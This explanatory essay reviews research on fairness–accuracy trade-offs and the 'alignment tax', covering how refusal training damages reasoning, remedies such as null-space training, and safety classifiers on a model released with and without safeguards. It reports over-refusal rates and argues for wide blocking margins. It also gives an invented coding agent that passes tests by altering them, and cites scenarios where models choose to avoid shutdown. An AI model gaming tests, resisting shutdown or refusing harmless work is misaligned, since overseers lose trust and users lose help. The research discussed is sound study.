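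Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. When a programme can help only a few people, those just above the cut-off and those just below it are almost equally likely to need help, so swapping some of them changes little. The models also predicted about as well for one group as for another. The researchers expect a larger loss of performance where a programme reaches further down the list, or where the data are much less informative about some groups. A court that detains 30% of defendants does reach further down than a ministry that helps about 3% of students, but the two studies also used different measures of fairness and of success, so the contrast between them doesn't confirm the explanation. In the Kansas data, precision stayed about the same at every list size the researchers tried.

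More recent work separates the best possible trade-off from the one a particular developer gets. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes the trade-off frontier, the set of best available combinations of fairness and performance, for yes-or-no decisions such as loans. Every point on the frontier comes from applying a separate cut-off for each group to each person's chance of success. For some measures of fairness, the best rule includes an upper cut-off, so that a lender prefers applicants who are less likely to repay. The frontier depends on the population, what each decision is worth to the lender and the applicants, and the chosen measure of fairness. It doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so better engineering can bring a lender to the frontier but can't move the frontier itself.

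Wilms and Heitz also give an example in which a training method produced separate cut-offs for two groups without access to the trait. This could happen in the lending example if the bank knew each applicant's postcode and the postcode revealed the group. A flexible model would then recover the lost $6,250, and the ban would cost the bank nothing because the model would still apply separate cut-offs.

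Many developers are probably not on the frontier. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million small models on public data about credit, employment and mortgages. Models of the same kind differed only in random details of their training. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. A developer could therefore choose the model with the smallest gap and lose very little accuracy. The largest exception was one type of model trained on the mortgage data, whose least discriminatory version was about 5% less accurate.

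American law can make a firm liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory policy that serves its business equally well. Hays and colleagues devised a rule for when a firm can stop searching for such a policy, which works much like a shadow price. If training one more model costs c and a unit of reduced disparity is worth b, the firm may stop once the expected improvement from another model is below c/b. Their method puts an upper limit on that improvement, which the firm can show to a court. After about 60 models, the expected gain had fallen to hundredths of a percent per model. Training all four million models cost about $165 in computing. But each model was trained on part of a sample of only 3,000 people. The group expects models trained on real lenders' far larger data sets to differ less from one another, so retraining might achieve less.

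### From measures to values

A trade-off between two measures is a trade-off between two values only if the measures accurately reflect those values. Fazelpour argues that people often assume they do, and gives three reasons why they may not.

A performance measure may be a poor stand-in for what matters. One health-care algorithm used patients' medical spending as a proxy for their need for care. Spending was an especially unreliable guide for Black patients, so a model could predict it accurately and still be wrong about who was ill. Making that model fairer might lower its measured accuracy while improving its estimates of need. The Broward County figures may have a similar problem, because "violent crime" in that data means an arrest for one. If police there were quicker to arrest Black offenders than white ones, part of the estimated 9% would reflect policing rather than danger to the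 public.

People also tend to use models alongside their own judgment, and Fazelpour and Buijsman both argue against London that the final decision is what counts. A less accurate model may lead to better decisions if its errors differ from those of the doctor using it, or if the doctor can tell when to overrule it.

Lastly, an update may make a model more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where its users had learned to rely on it. A developer who requires the new version to stay consistent with the old one gives up some measured accuracy, but users may get better results.

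A constraint can still lead to a bad outcome. In another of Fazelpour's examples, a lender equalises approval rates by lending to people who can't repay. They default, their credit scores fall, and the gap between the groups grows. The measured trade-off was less accuracy for more fairness, but the actual result was less of both. Fazelpour accepts that real conflicts between values remain.

### When free choice does not find the best option

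A wider choice of possible models helps only if the developer can tell which one is best. The restricted-set argument compares the best possible model with the best possible model under a constraint, and judges both by the real goal. In practice, a developer has limited data, a training method that finds a good model but seldom the best one, and a benchmark that roughly represents the goal. A constraint can therefore improve results in several ways.

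A constraint can supply information that the data lack. Suppose a bank has records of 200 loans, and all nine borrowers born on the last day of a month happened to repay. An unrestricted model may learn to favour such birthdays. If a rule prevents the model from using them, its score on the old loans falls slightly, but its decisions about new applicants improve. Rodolfa and colleagues saw something like this in Kansas. They chose the best model separately for each ethnic group, which allows more freedom than using one model for everybody. For Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the data, the freer method was worse at equalising recall on later data, apparently because a model could look good on such a small group by luck. When the researchers raised the Hispanic share above 20%, the disadvantage disappeared.

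A constraint can also help when training has stopped short of the best model. If the best possible score is 90 but training reaches only 80, a constraint that lowers the best possible score to 88 still lets the model improve by up to 8 points. Fallah and colleagues show that a model estimated from limited data generally falls short of the frontier, and that the shortfall can be much worse for one group than for another. When different characteristics predict default in the two groups, a lender that can't learn about its applicants from other sources should collect repayment data on similar numbers of people from each group. A lender that has to report its errors by group has a reason to collect those data, which can improve its predictions for both groups.

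When a constraint lowers a model's score, some of the lost points may never have represented real work. In an invented example, a coding agent passes 75 of 100 tasks, 60 by fixing the program and 15 by altering the tests that check it. Its developer then forbids it to alter the tests, and it passes 62, all by fixing the program. Its score has fallen by 13 points, but it fixes two more programs than before. In practice, someone would have to inspect the passes to know which were real.

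In the last example, as in the health-care case, the constraint lowers the score but improves what the score was supposed to measure. In the birthday and unfinished-training examples, the constraint can raise the score itself on new cases. The inequality still holds, because it is true by definition, but nobody can use it alone to predict what will happen to a particular model.

### The geometry of the alignment tax

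*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to make such a prediction for language models. A language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Researchers have found, for instance, that a single direction largely governs whether some models refuse a request.

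Let v and c be vectors of length 1, with an angle α between them, where v is the direction in which a model becomes safer and c the direction in which it becomes better at some task. Safety training shifts the model's internal representation by a vector δ. The length of δ can't exceed a limit B, because developers penalise a model during training for departing too far from its original answers. The safety gain ΔS is how far δ moves the representation along v, and the capability change ΔC is how far δ moves it along c.

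Only the plane that contains v and c matters. Place c along the horizontal axis, so that c = (1, 0) and v = (cos α, sin α), and write δ = (x, y). Then

ΔC = x and ΔS = x cos α + y sin α.

For any chosen capability change x, the budget allows y to be at most √(B² − x²). Using all of it gives the largest safety gain:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of v that lies in the span of the capability directions. The most safety available without changing any capability is B√(1 − τ). With one capability, τ = cos² α, so this maximum is B sin α.

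If B = 1 and α = 120°, a developer who uses the whole budget for safety gets ΔS = 1 and ΔC = cos 120° = −0.5. Holding capability fixed still allows a safety gain of sin 120°, or about 0.87. The developer can therefore get the first 87% of the possible safety gain without losing capability, but getting the remaining 13% lowers capability by half a unit.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Capability change at full safety gain | Safety gain with capability fixed |
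|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The tax rate τ is 0.25 at both 60° and 120° because squaring the cosine removes its sign, yet at 60° full safety training raises capability by 0.5 instead of lowering it. So τ measures how entangled safety and capability are, meaning how hard it is to change one without the other. "Tax rate" is a misleading name because τ doesn't measure a loss.

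Young sometimes overlooks this. The paper describes angles near 0° as "the hard problem", in which every gain in safety reduces capability by almost as much. But at α = 0° the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, and the hard case is 180°. Young may have meant a dangerous ability that a developer wants to remove, but then the safety direction points away from that ability and the angle is again close to 180°. The paper does keep the sign in a result on "negative tax", where improving capability also improves safety.

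In the 60° case, the safety requirement raises the model's capability by 0.5 compared with before training. This is consistent with the restricted-set argument, because a developer who cared only about capability could have spent the same budget on that and gained 1. The alignment tax is negative when measured as the score before training minus the score afterwards, but the developer has still given up a further gain of 0.5. Whether this matters depends on whether anybody would otherwise have spent the budget on capability.

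When a model has several capabilities, each has its own angle to the safety direction. Suppose coding has an overlap with safety of −0.5, reading has one of +0.3, and the two are at right angles to each other. Full safety training then lowers coding by 0.5 and raises reading by 0.3, but the average over both shows a loss of only 0.1. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports similarly uneven losses in a model trained on preferences and tested on three tasks. The model kept its ability to extract information, lost 3.5 points at producing structured output for software tools, and failed badly at a routing task in all eight runs. A task's absence from the preference data doesn't explain the damage, because extraction was absent too and was unharmed. The results are consistent with Young's account, but three tasks are too few to show what caused the differences.

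Young also argues that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between two safety aims, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, if the capability pulls them in opposite directions. The restricted-set argument casts doubt on this. Suppose two aims are at right angles, and a capability overlaps by 0.5 with one and by −0.5 with the other. Without any restriction, a budget of 1 allows a gain of 0.71 in both aims. With the capability held fixed, Young's formula gives 0.82. But 0.82 is a fraction of the largest gain still possible for either aim alone, which the restriction has cut from 1 to 0.87. In the original units, the gain is still 0.82 × 0.87 = 0.71, because the best compromise already left the capability unchanged.

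### Which part shrinks in larger models

Young's theory also bears on whether the problem will disappear as models grow. A model with d dimensions has to represent far more than d features, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. Some overlap exists only because space is short. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves and would remain however much space there was. Young writes

τ = τ₀ + R(d),

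where τ₀ is the overlap that comes from the tasks and R(d) is the overlap caused by crowding. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so m capabilities that have nothing to do with safety add about m/d. If m is 400, R is about 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.05 in one with 8,000. If the number of capabilities doubles along with the dimensions, R stays at 0.1. Random overlaps are also as likely to be positive as negative, so the part that shrinks is not, on average, a loss at all.

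A capability with a built-in overlap of −0.5 contributes 0.25 whatever the model's size. Young suggests persuasive writing as a possible case, since persuading and manipulating both require imagining what the reader believes and feels. Knowledge of chemistry may be another, because the same facts help a chemist make medicines and poisons. These examples are illustrations, not measurements. Young proposes measuring the overlap for each task in small and large models of the same family to see whether it keeps falling or levels off.

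Existing evidence on size is suggestive but doesn't provide that test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* summarises experiments in which RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. If only crowding changed with size, the loss should have shrunk towards zero. The angle would have had to fall below 90° for the loss to become a gain.

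*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that wider models and better training data remove the tax altogether. A small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series showed no sign of a conflict that the paper had found in an earlier generation, which the paper attributes to the choice of training data. It also reports that a negative correlation turned positive in all five model families once it divided benchmark scores by model width. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because dividing two unrelated scores by the same number can make them appear related. But if better data can remove the conflict in a model of the same size, then a tax that persists as models grow may come from the data developers happened to use and isn't necessarily permanent.

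Other work partly supports the geometric account. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests methods that steer a model by shifting its internal representations while it answers. Methods whose shifts overlapped more with the directions used for ordinary tasks seemed to damage those tasks more, as Young would predict, but the paper calls such diagnostics "informative but not decisive". *EvalSafetyGap* describes studies that traced refusal to particular components in some models. This would fit a small overlap between refusal and other abilities, although the survey warns that it doesn't prove that safety training leaves reasoning unaffected. Null-space training applies the idea more directly by confining changes to directions that don't affect chosen abilities.

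Conversely, a company can make a safe model less safe by training it further on the company's own task. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well a developer can preserve both safety and capability. These limits depend partly on how similar the training data are.

Young's whole account assumes that a model represents properties such as safety as directions. If the model represents safety in a more complicated way, the angle between two directions won't predict how much performance will fall. Even if the assumption holds for a small change, a large one may rotate the directions. A single direction may also be too crude to separate a homework question about chemistry from a request for help with a poison. The theory also takes the safety direction as given. A developer who has chosen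 the wrong direction can move the model along it with little loss of performance and end up with a model that scores well on a safety test but is no safer.

The theory also describes average behaviour over many inputs, but people who want to misuse a model look for the inputs on which its safeguards fail. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) draws a parallel with control engineering, where making even a simple control system robust against the worst disturbances reduces its performance under average ones. Young likewise expects the tax to be higher for safety that must withstand deliberate attack.

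## What training a model to refuse does to its other abilities

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests is by example. A developer pairs such requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights (its parameters) until it refuses them. The model uses the same weights to do mathematics and write programs, so the training can damage skills unrelated to safety. In published experiments, the damage ranges from none to the loss of two-thirds of a model's accuracy.

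### Early findings

Some of the first measurements tested the effect of a prompt rather than of training to refuse. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The small models did worse on programming and language tests with the prompt, presumably because it confused them, while the large ones did about as well as without it.

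Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed the model's weights to make InstructGPT, and its benchmark scores fell. To preserve its earlier abilities, they combined updates that raised the reward with updates that made the model better at predicting text from its original pretraining data. This greatly reduced the losses in reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French, and people liked the model's answers just as much.

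*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) is the source of the often repeated finding that RLHF lowers small models' test scores and raises those of large models. The large models improved only on tests without worked examples, and did as well as before when examples were included. The training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so these gains don't show that a model can learn to refuse without losing other abilities. The paper attributes a gain in programming to better instruction-following.

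Another early remedy was to average weights. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF harmed translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that model merging was the best of the remedies they compared. Merging sets each weight to a value between its old one and its new one:

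w = (1 − a) × w(before) + a × w(after), with a between 0 and 1.

Merging restores lost abilities, but it also weakens refusals. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested merging on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Safety training had cut the model's score for following precise instructions from 67.3 to 43.3, and merging brought it back to 62.1. But its score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, fell from 99.9 to 83.3.

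### The "Safety Tax" experiments

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, all built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to refuse harmful requests. They compared two sets of 1,000 training examples. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same short thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning about the request.

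The researchers measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). For safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had a separate model judge how many of the answers were harmful. These are the percentages for the main model, s1.1-32B:

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
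|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal training almost eliminated the model's harmful answers, but it lowered its average accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. That average gives the 30 AIME questions as much weight as the 500 in MATH500, but the loss is still large if every question counts equally. By that count, the model went from 586 correct answers out of 728 to 318, a fall of 37 points.

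The model lost far fewer points with SafeChain, 7.1, or 5 if every question counts equally. But it still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions, almost twice the rate of the original Qwen model.

The other two models lost about 15 points each on GPQA after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, one of them, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost just one point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points after SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers at 29.5% before and 30.5% after. Calling this loss a "tax" is slightly misleading, since the word implies that losing performance always brings some benefit.

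One example in the paper, a request for the "f word" in Spanish, also raises a doubt about what counts as harmful, since a language teacher might reasonably answer it. Before safety training, s1.1-32B found the word after more than 700 words of reasoning. After training on SafeChain, it still tried to answer but no longer found the right word.

The experiment is also harsher than what a company would normally do, because Huang and colleagues trained on only safety examples in the last stage. DeepSeek describes the final training stage of R1, the model that inspired the set-up, as meant to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. The 31-point loss is therefore best read as the result of a crude method, and a good deal of later work has tried to find out why it is so large.

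### How the damage happens

One cause is forgetting. At each step of training, the computer works out a small adjustment to every weight, and this list of adjustments is a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Let s be the step that safety training wants to take and r the direction that would most improve reasoning. For a small step,

change in reasoning ≈ s · r.

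If s = (−3, 4) and r = (1, 0), reasoning gets worse by 3 units. Nothing checks for this in pure safety training, so the losses add up over hundreds of steps. The idea resembles Young's geometry, but the directions here are in the model's weights instead of its internal representations. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* presents such interference as only one of several causes, which include poorly chosen data and badly set training options.

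Mismatched training data is another explanation. Safety examples usually come from people or from a different model, so a model trained to reproduce them learns their way of reasoning as well as learning to refuse. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found that as they raised the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% and the model's answers to mathematics problems grew less like its earlier ones. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers whatever caused the decline. A stronger test is to change the style of the examples and keep their content.

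Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They replaced rewrites that exceeded 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) or commented on the task instead of doing it with the original text. With 600 training examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. The two experiments give different figures for 600 unrewritten examples, 16.4% and 29.0%, so single results here can be off by more than ten points. The gain from rewriting was much larger, at about 37 points.

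DirectRefusal may be an extreme case of mismatch. Its examples all contain the same brief thought, and a model trained on them might learn to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. If so, the model still has some of the ability it appears to have lost but no longer uses it.

### Keeping the training away from other abilities

If forgetting comes from steps in the wrong direction, a developer can restrict the directions. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with a method that Niu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, each of which turns an input k into an output Wk. The researchers run the model on 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and programming, and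 collect the inputs that reach each matrix as the columns of a matrix K. A change Δ to the weights has no effect on these questions if ΔK = 0, because then

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK.

Changes that satisfy this condition form the null space of K. For example, suppose one row of W is (2, 1) and ordinary questions only produce inputs of the form (a, 0), so the output is 2a. Changing the row to (2, 6) doesn't affect that output, but a harmful request with the input (0, 1) now gives 6 instead of 1, and the model can use this difference to refuse.

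During training, a separate safety model scores the answers, and the method removes the part of each step that would affect how the model answers the ordinary questions. Real inputs use every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues have to treat directions below a small threshold as unused. When they recorded 2,000 ordinary questions instead of 500, fewer unused directions remained, and the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe. The guarantee covers only abilities that the recorded questions exercise.

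*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a similar idea called orthogonal gradient projection. The method takes 100 to 200 examples of each ability to protect and computes the direction in which training on them would move the weights. It then removes the part of each safety training update that lies along those directions. For example, if the direction for a protected ability is (1, 0), an update of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

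How well this works depends on what the developer protects. When the method protected only helpfulness, a Qwen model's score on short factual questions fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. Protecting truthfulness as well brought the score back to about 3.3%. The directions also shift as the weights change, and a version that never recalculated them scored 1.5%. Training with the method took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain safety training and just over 4 hours for mixing in ordinary data.

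Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on harmful requests and on reasoning problems at the same time. For each harmful request, the model earns four rewards:

- one for assessing the danger in its reasoning;
- one for keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer;
- one for an answer that agrees with the reasoning;
- one for offering something safe and useful along with the refusal.

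The researchers call these rewards verifiable, but another language model assigns them based on written guidelines. Only the mathematics and programming rewards come from checking an answer or running a program.

SAVeR² also corrects a safety step only if it would harm reasoning:

- if s · r ≥ 0, keep s;
- if s · r < 0, replace s with s − (s · r / |r|²) r.

With r = (1, 0), the step (−3, 4) again becomes (0, 4). But the step (3, 4), which helps reasoning, stays unchanged, whereas orthogonal projection would cut it to (0, 4) and lose the benefit. In practice the correction made only a modest difference. A 7-billion-parameter model that started at 92.8% on MATH500 ended at 93.1% with the correction and 90.6% without it. Huang and colleagues saw a drop of 43 points on the same test, so most of the improvement over their method must come from the rest of the procedure.

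### Safety material in pretraining

All these remedies repair a model after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether some of that repair could be done during pretraining instead. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On topics that the synthetic documents had not covered, it fell from 40% to 6%.

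Removing discussion of AI from the training text helped less, leaving 31% misaligned choices on the first set of questions. Apparently, reading about an AI resisting a temptation is better for a model than never reading about the temptation. However, these scenarios test what a model says it would do with power or secrecy, not whether it refuses a request for a nerve agent, so this method complements refusal training but can't replace it.

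### What remains of the tax

The table gives a main result for each remedy, in percent. The tests and models differ, so it can't rank the methods.

| Remedy and model | Safety, before → after | Capability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space training, Qwen2.5-7B | Successful attacks: 13.8 → 0.5 | General knowledge: 71.7 → 71.7 |
| Orthogonal projection, Llama 3.1 8B | StrongREJECT: 56.6 → 94.5 | Following precise instructions: 67.3 → 57.7 |
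| Rewritten examples, s1.1-7B | Safe answers: 38.3 → 96.3 | Four reasoning tests: 57.8 → 48.7 |
| SAVeR², a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Average of safety tests: 44.0 → 92.8 | Five general tests: 65.5 → 64.8 |
| Safety material in pretraining, 6.9B, after ordinary post-training | Misaligned choices: 34 → 9 | Seven general tests: 49 → 45 |

Every remedy that was compared with plain training in the same experiments preserved far more of the model's ability. Plain training on DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-7B's score from 57.8% to 18.5%. Rewriting the examples recovered about three-quarters of that loss, but the model still scored 9 points lower than before training and was slightly less safe than the plainly trained version, which gave safe answers 99.5% of the time.

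A small average loss can hide larger losses on individual tests. The SAVeR² model lost less than a point overall but 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. In a study by Tice and colleagues, adding safety documents throughout pretraining lowered scores by 11 points on each of two tests of everyday science and physical common sense. They trained only one model of each kind because of the expense, so some of the drop may be due to chance. Adding the documents only near the end of training lowered scores by about 2 points on average and kept most of the benefit.

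In one experiment, Xie and colleagues used the rewritten examples to train a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. Average safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but it shows that refusal training doesn't always reduce reasoning ability.

A model can keep its mathematics scores after safety training and still refuse many more harmless requests. Before safety training, the model in Sun and colleagues' test refused 4.7% of harmless requests that looked dangerous (such tests include questions like how to kill a computer process). After SAVeR² training without harmless examples, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but safety on two tests also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

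Xie and colleagues' results suggest why. Training s1.1-7B on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its safety from 38.3% to 89.3%, so the model could probably already recognise harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them. But the same ten examples cut the share of harmless, dangerous-looking requests it answered from 100% to 51.8%, and 1,000 examples cut it to 49.8%. The model had mostly learned to refuse, without learning which requests to refuse. To learn that, a model needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. A different dataset, R1-ACT, includes harmless requests that the model should assess and then answer. After training on all of it, the model answered 81.2% of the harmless test requests, but only 43.8% after training on ten examples that were all harmful.

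### Predicting what people do

Some losses of ability don't show up in tests of mathematics, knowledge or programming. Economists and social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate people, which requires a model to predict what people do even when they behave badly. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether post-training affects this ability by comparing 120 pairs of models, each a base model and the post-trained ("aligned") version from the same developer.

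The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that real people had made in four kinds of game, each played over several rounds:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which shrinks with each delay.
- In persuasion, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends messages to a buyer over 20 rounds. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to learn whether to trust the messages.
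- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to trade with someone else.
- The matrix games were ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other, and of Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and everything that had happened so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word. If it gave "accept" 30% and "reject" 60%, its predicted chance of acceptance was 30/(30 + 60), or one in three. They then correlated the predictions with people's choices. They excluded a pair of models from a game if either model gave too little probability to the possible answers, or if both predicted poorly.

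| Game | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. When both models received the same plain text, the base model still won five times as often as the aligned one. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned ones. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was larger for bigger models, at 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion parameters and 0.22 for those with fewer than 3 billion.

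The aligned models predicted people's choices better than the base models in simpler situations. They won 57 comparisons to 14 on games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries, where there is no opponent. In the longer games, they also predicted the first round of bargaining better, by 61 to 32, but the base models won by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

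Shapira and colleagues explain this by a difference between what people approve of and what they do. In a single round, people often behave roughly as game theory recommends, and the aligned models' predictions were closer to those recommendations. Over several rounds people also bluff, bear grudges and punish unfairness. Human raters are unlikely to reward a model for such behaviour, so RLHF makes it seem less probable. In theory, the standard method produces a model whose probabilities are

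p(aligned) ∝ p(base) × exp(reward/β),

where β controls how far training may move the model. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that 40% of people would reject an insulting offer and 60% would accept it. If raters prefer acceptance by 1 unit of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of acceptance by e², or about 7.4. The model now predicts that 92% would accept.

The researchers argue that forgetting can't be the main cause, because a model that had simply lost ability would do worse everywhere. That is plausible but not conclusive, since forgetting can affect one ability and spare another, as in the orthogonal projection results. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of training to refuse. Its aligned models had gone through all of their developers' post-training, and most of the effect may come from learning to be agreeable. Another limitation is that the people in these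 games were playing against language models, though they didn't know this for certain.

A model can be held to a norm without predicting that everyone else will follow it, just as a good judge knows how fraudsters behave. If a model does make that mistake, a company that wants to simulate angry customers can use a base model instead, provided the developer has released one.

### From small open models to frontier models

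Nearly all these experiments used openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current systems. Larger size seems to reduce the damage to reasoning. On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both sizes of s1.1, plain training on DirectRefusal lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 47 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 26. A 26-point loss is still large, however, and the difficulty with predicting people grew with size.

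DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is the only very large model in this group. After SAVeR² training, its score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The small drop is encouraging, but MMLU is not a sensitive test of the damage. When safety training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score for following precise instructions by 24 points, its MMLU score fell by only 2.

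The experiments may also overstate or understate how much ability a model loses when it is trained to refuse. Most add safety training to a finished model, while a large company can mix safety examples with the rest of its training data, as Ouyang and colleagues did with pretraining text. Mixing should make the loss smaller. But many of the starting models had already learned to refuse the most obvious requests, so the experiments measure the loss from further safety training and leave out any loss from the earlier training. To measure the whole loss for a frontier model, someone would need versions that differ only in their refusal training. For closed models, only the developer could build these versions, and outsiders usually can't even get the base model.

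Researchers making such a comparison have to measure safety and capability on the same model, because either score alone can mislead. When Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on the original examples instead of the rewritten ones, the model lost no accuracy. But its average safety score also stayed at 38.3%, so the result doesn't show that a model can be made safer without losing accuracy. A model can also appear safe only because it is too damaged to write a coherent answer to a harmful request.

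*EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting safety and capability separately, even when they are measured together. The results for orthogonal projection show why. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports an "average gain" of 33% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is the mean percentage change across ten tests. On short factual questions, the model went from 1.9% correct to 3.3%, which counts as a gain of 73%. Its score for following precise instructions fell by almost 10 points, which counts as a loss of only 14%. In the average, 14 more correct answers per thousand therefore outweigh 96 more failures per thousand, and a developer who looked only at that figure would not know that the model had become worse at following instructions.

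## What blocking requests costs users: one model released with and without safeguards

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that block many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so apart from chance, any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards.

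This makes the release a natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher set up. Unlike a model that has been through extra refusal training, Fable 5 certainly still has the abilities of the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, so the two differ only in delivered capability. But the comparison leaves out anything the model lost in the post-training that both versions share. Most of the figures for Mythos 5 also come from Anthropic, because the company did not release that version publicly and only selected outsiders, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could test it.

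### Classifiers, fallbacks and the safety margin

Fable 5's safeguards are mostly safety classifiers. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a separate language model. The two results together determine whether to block. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

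Users whose requests are blocked usually still get an answer. Anthropic's own apps send the flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and notify the user. Developers who build products on Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, or API, get a refusal with a stated reason unless they turn on this fallback. The Decoder points out that Anthropic also charges for rerouted requests.

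According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, the classifiers catch more of the harmful requests that look almost innocent, and someone who gets slightly past a classifier usually reaches only harmless material.

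A simple calculation shows why a developer might want a very wide margin. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the extra harm someone could do with Fable 5's answer instead of the fallback's, and C what a harmless user loses by getting the fallback's answer. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

If C is $1 and H is $1 million (both invented), the developer should block any request with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. A better fallback lowers C, which gives the developer a reason to block more requests. If C falls to 10 cents, the threshold drops to about one in ten million.

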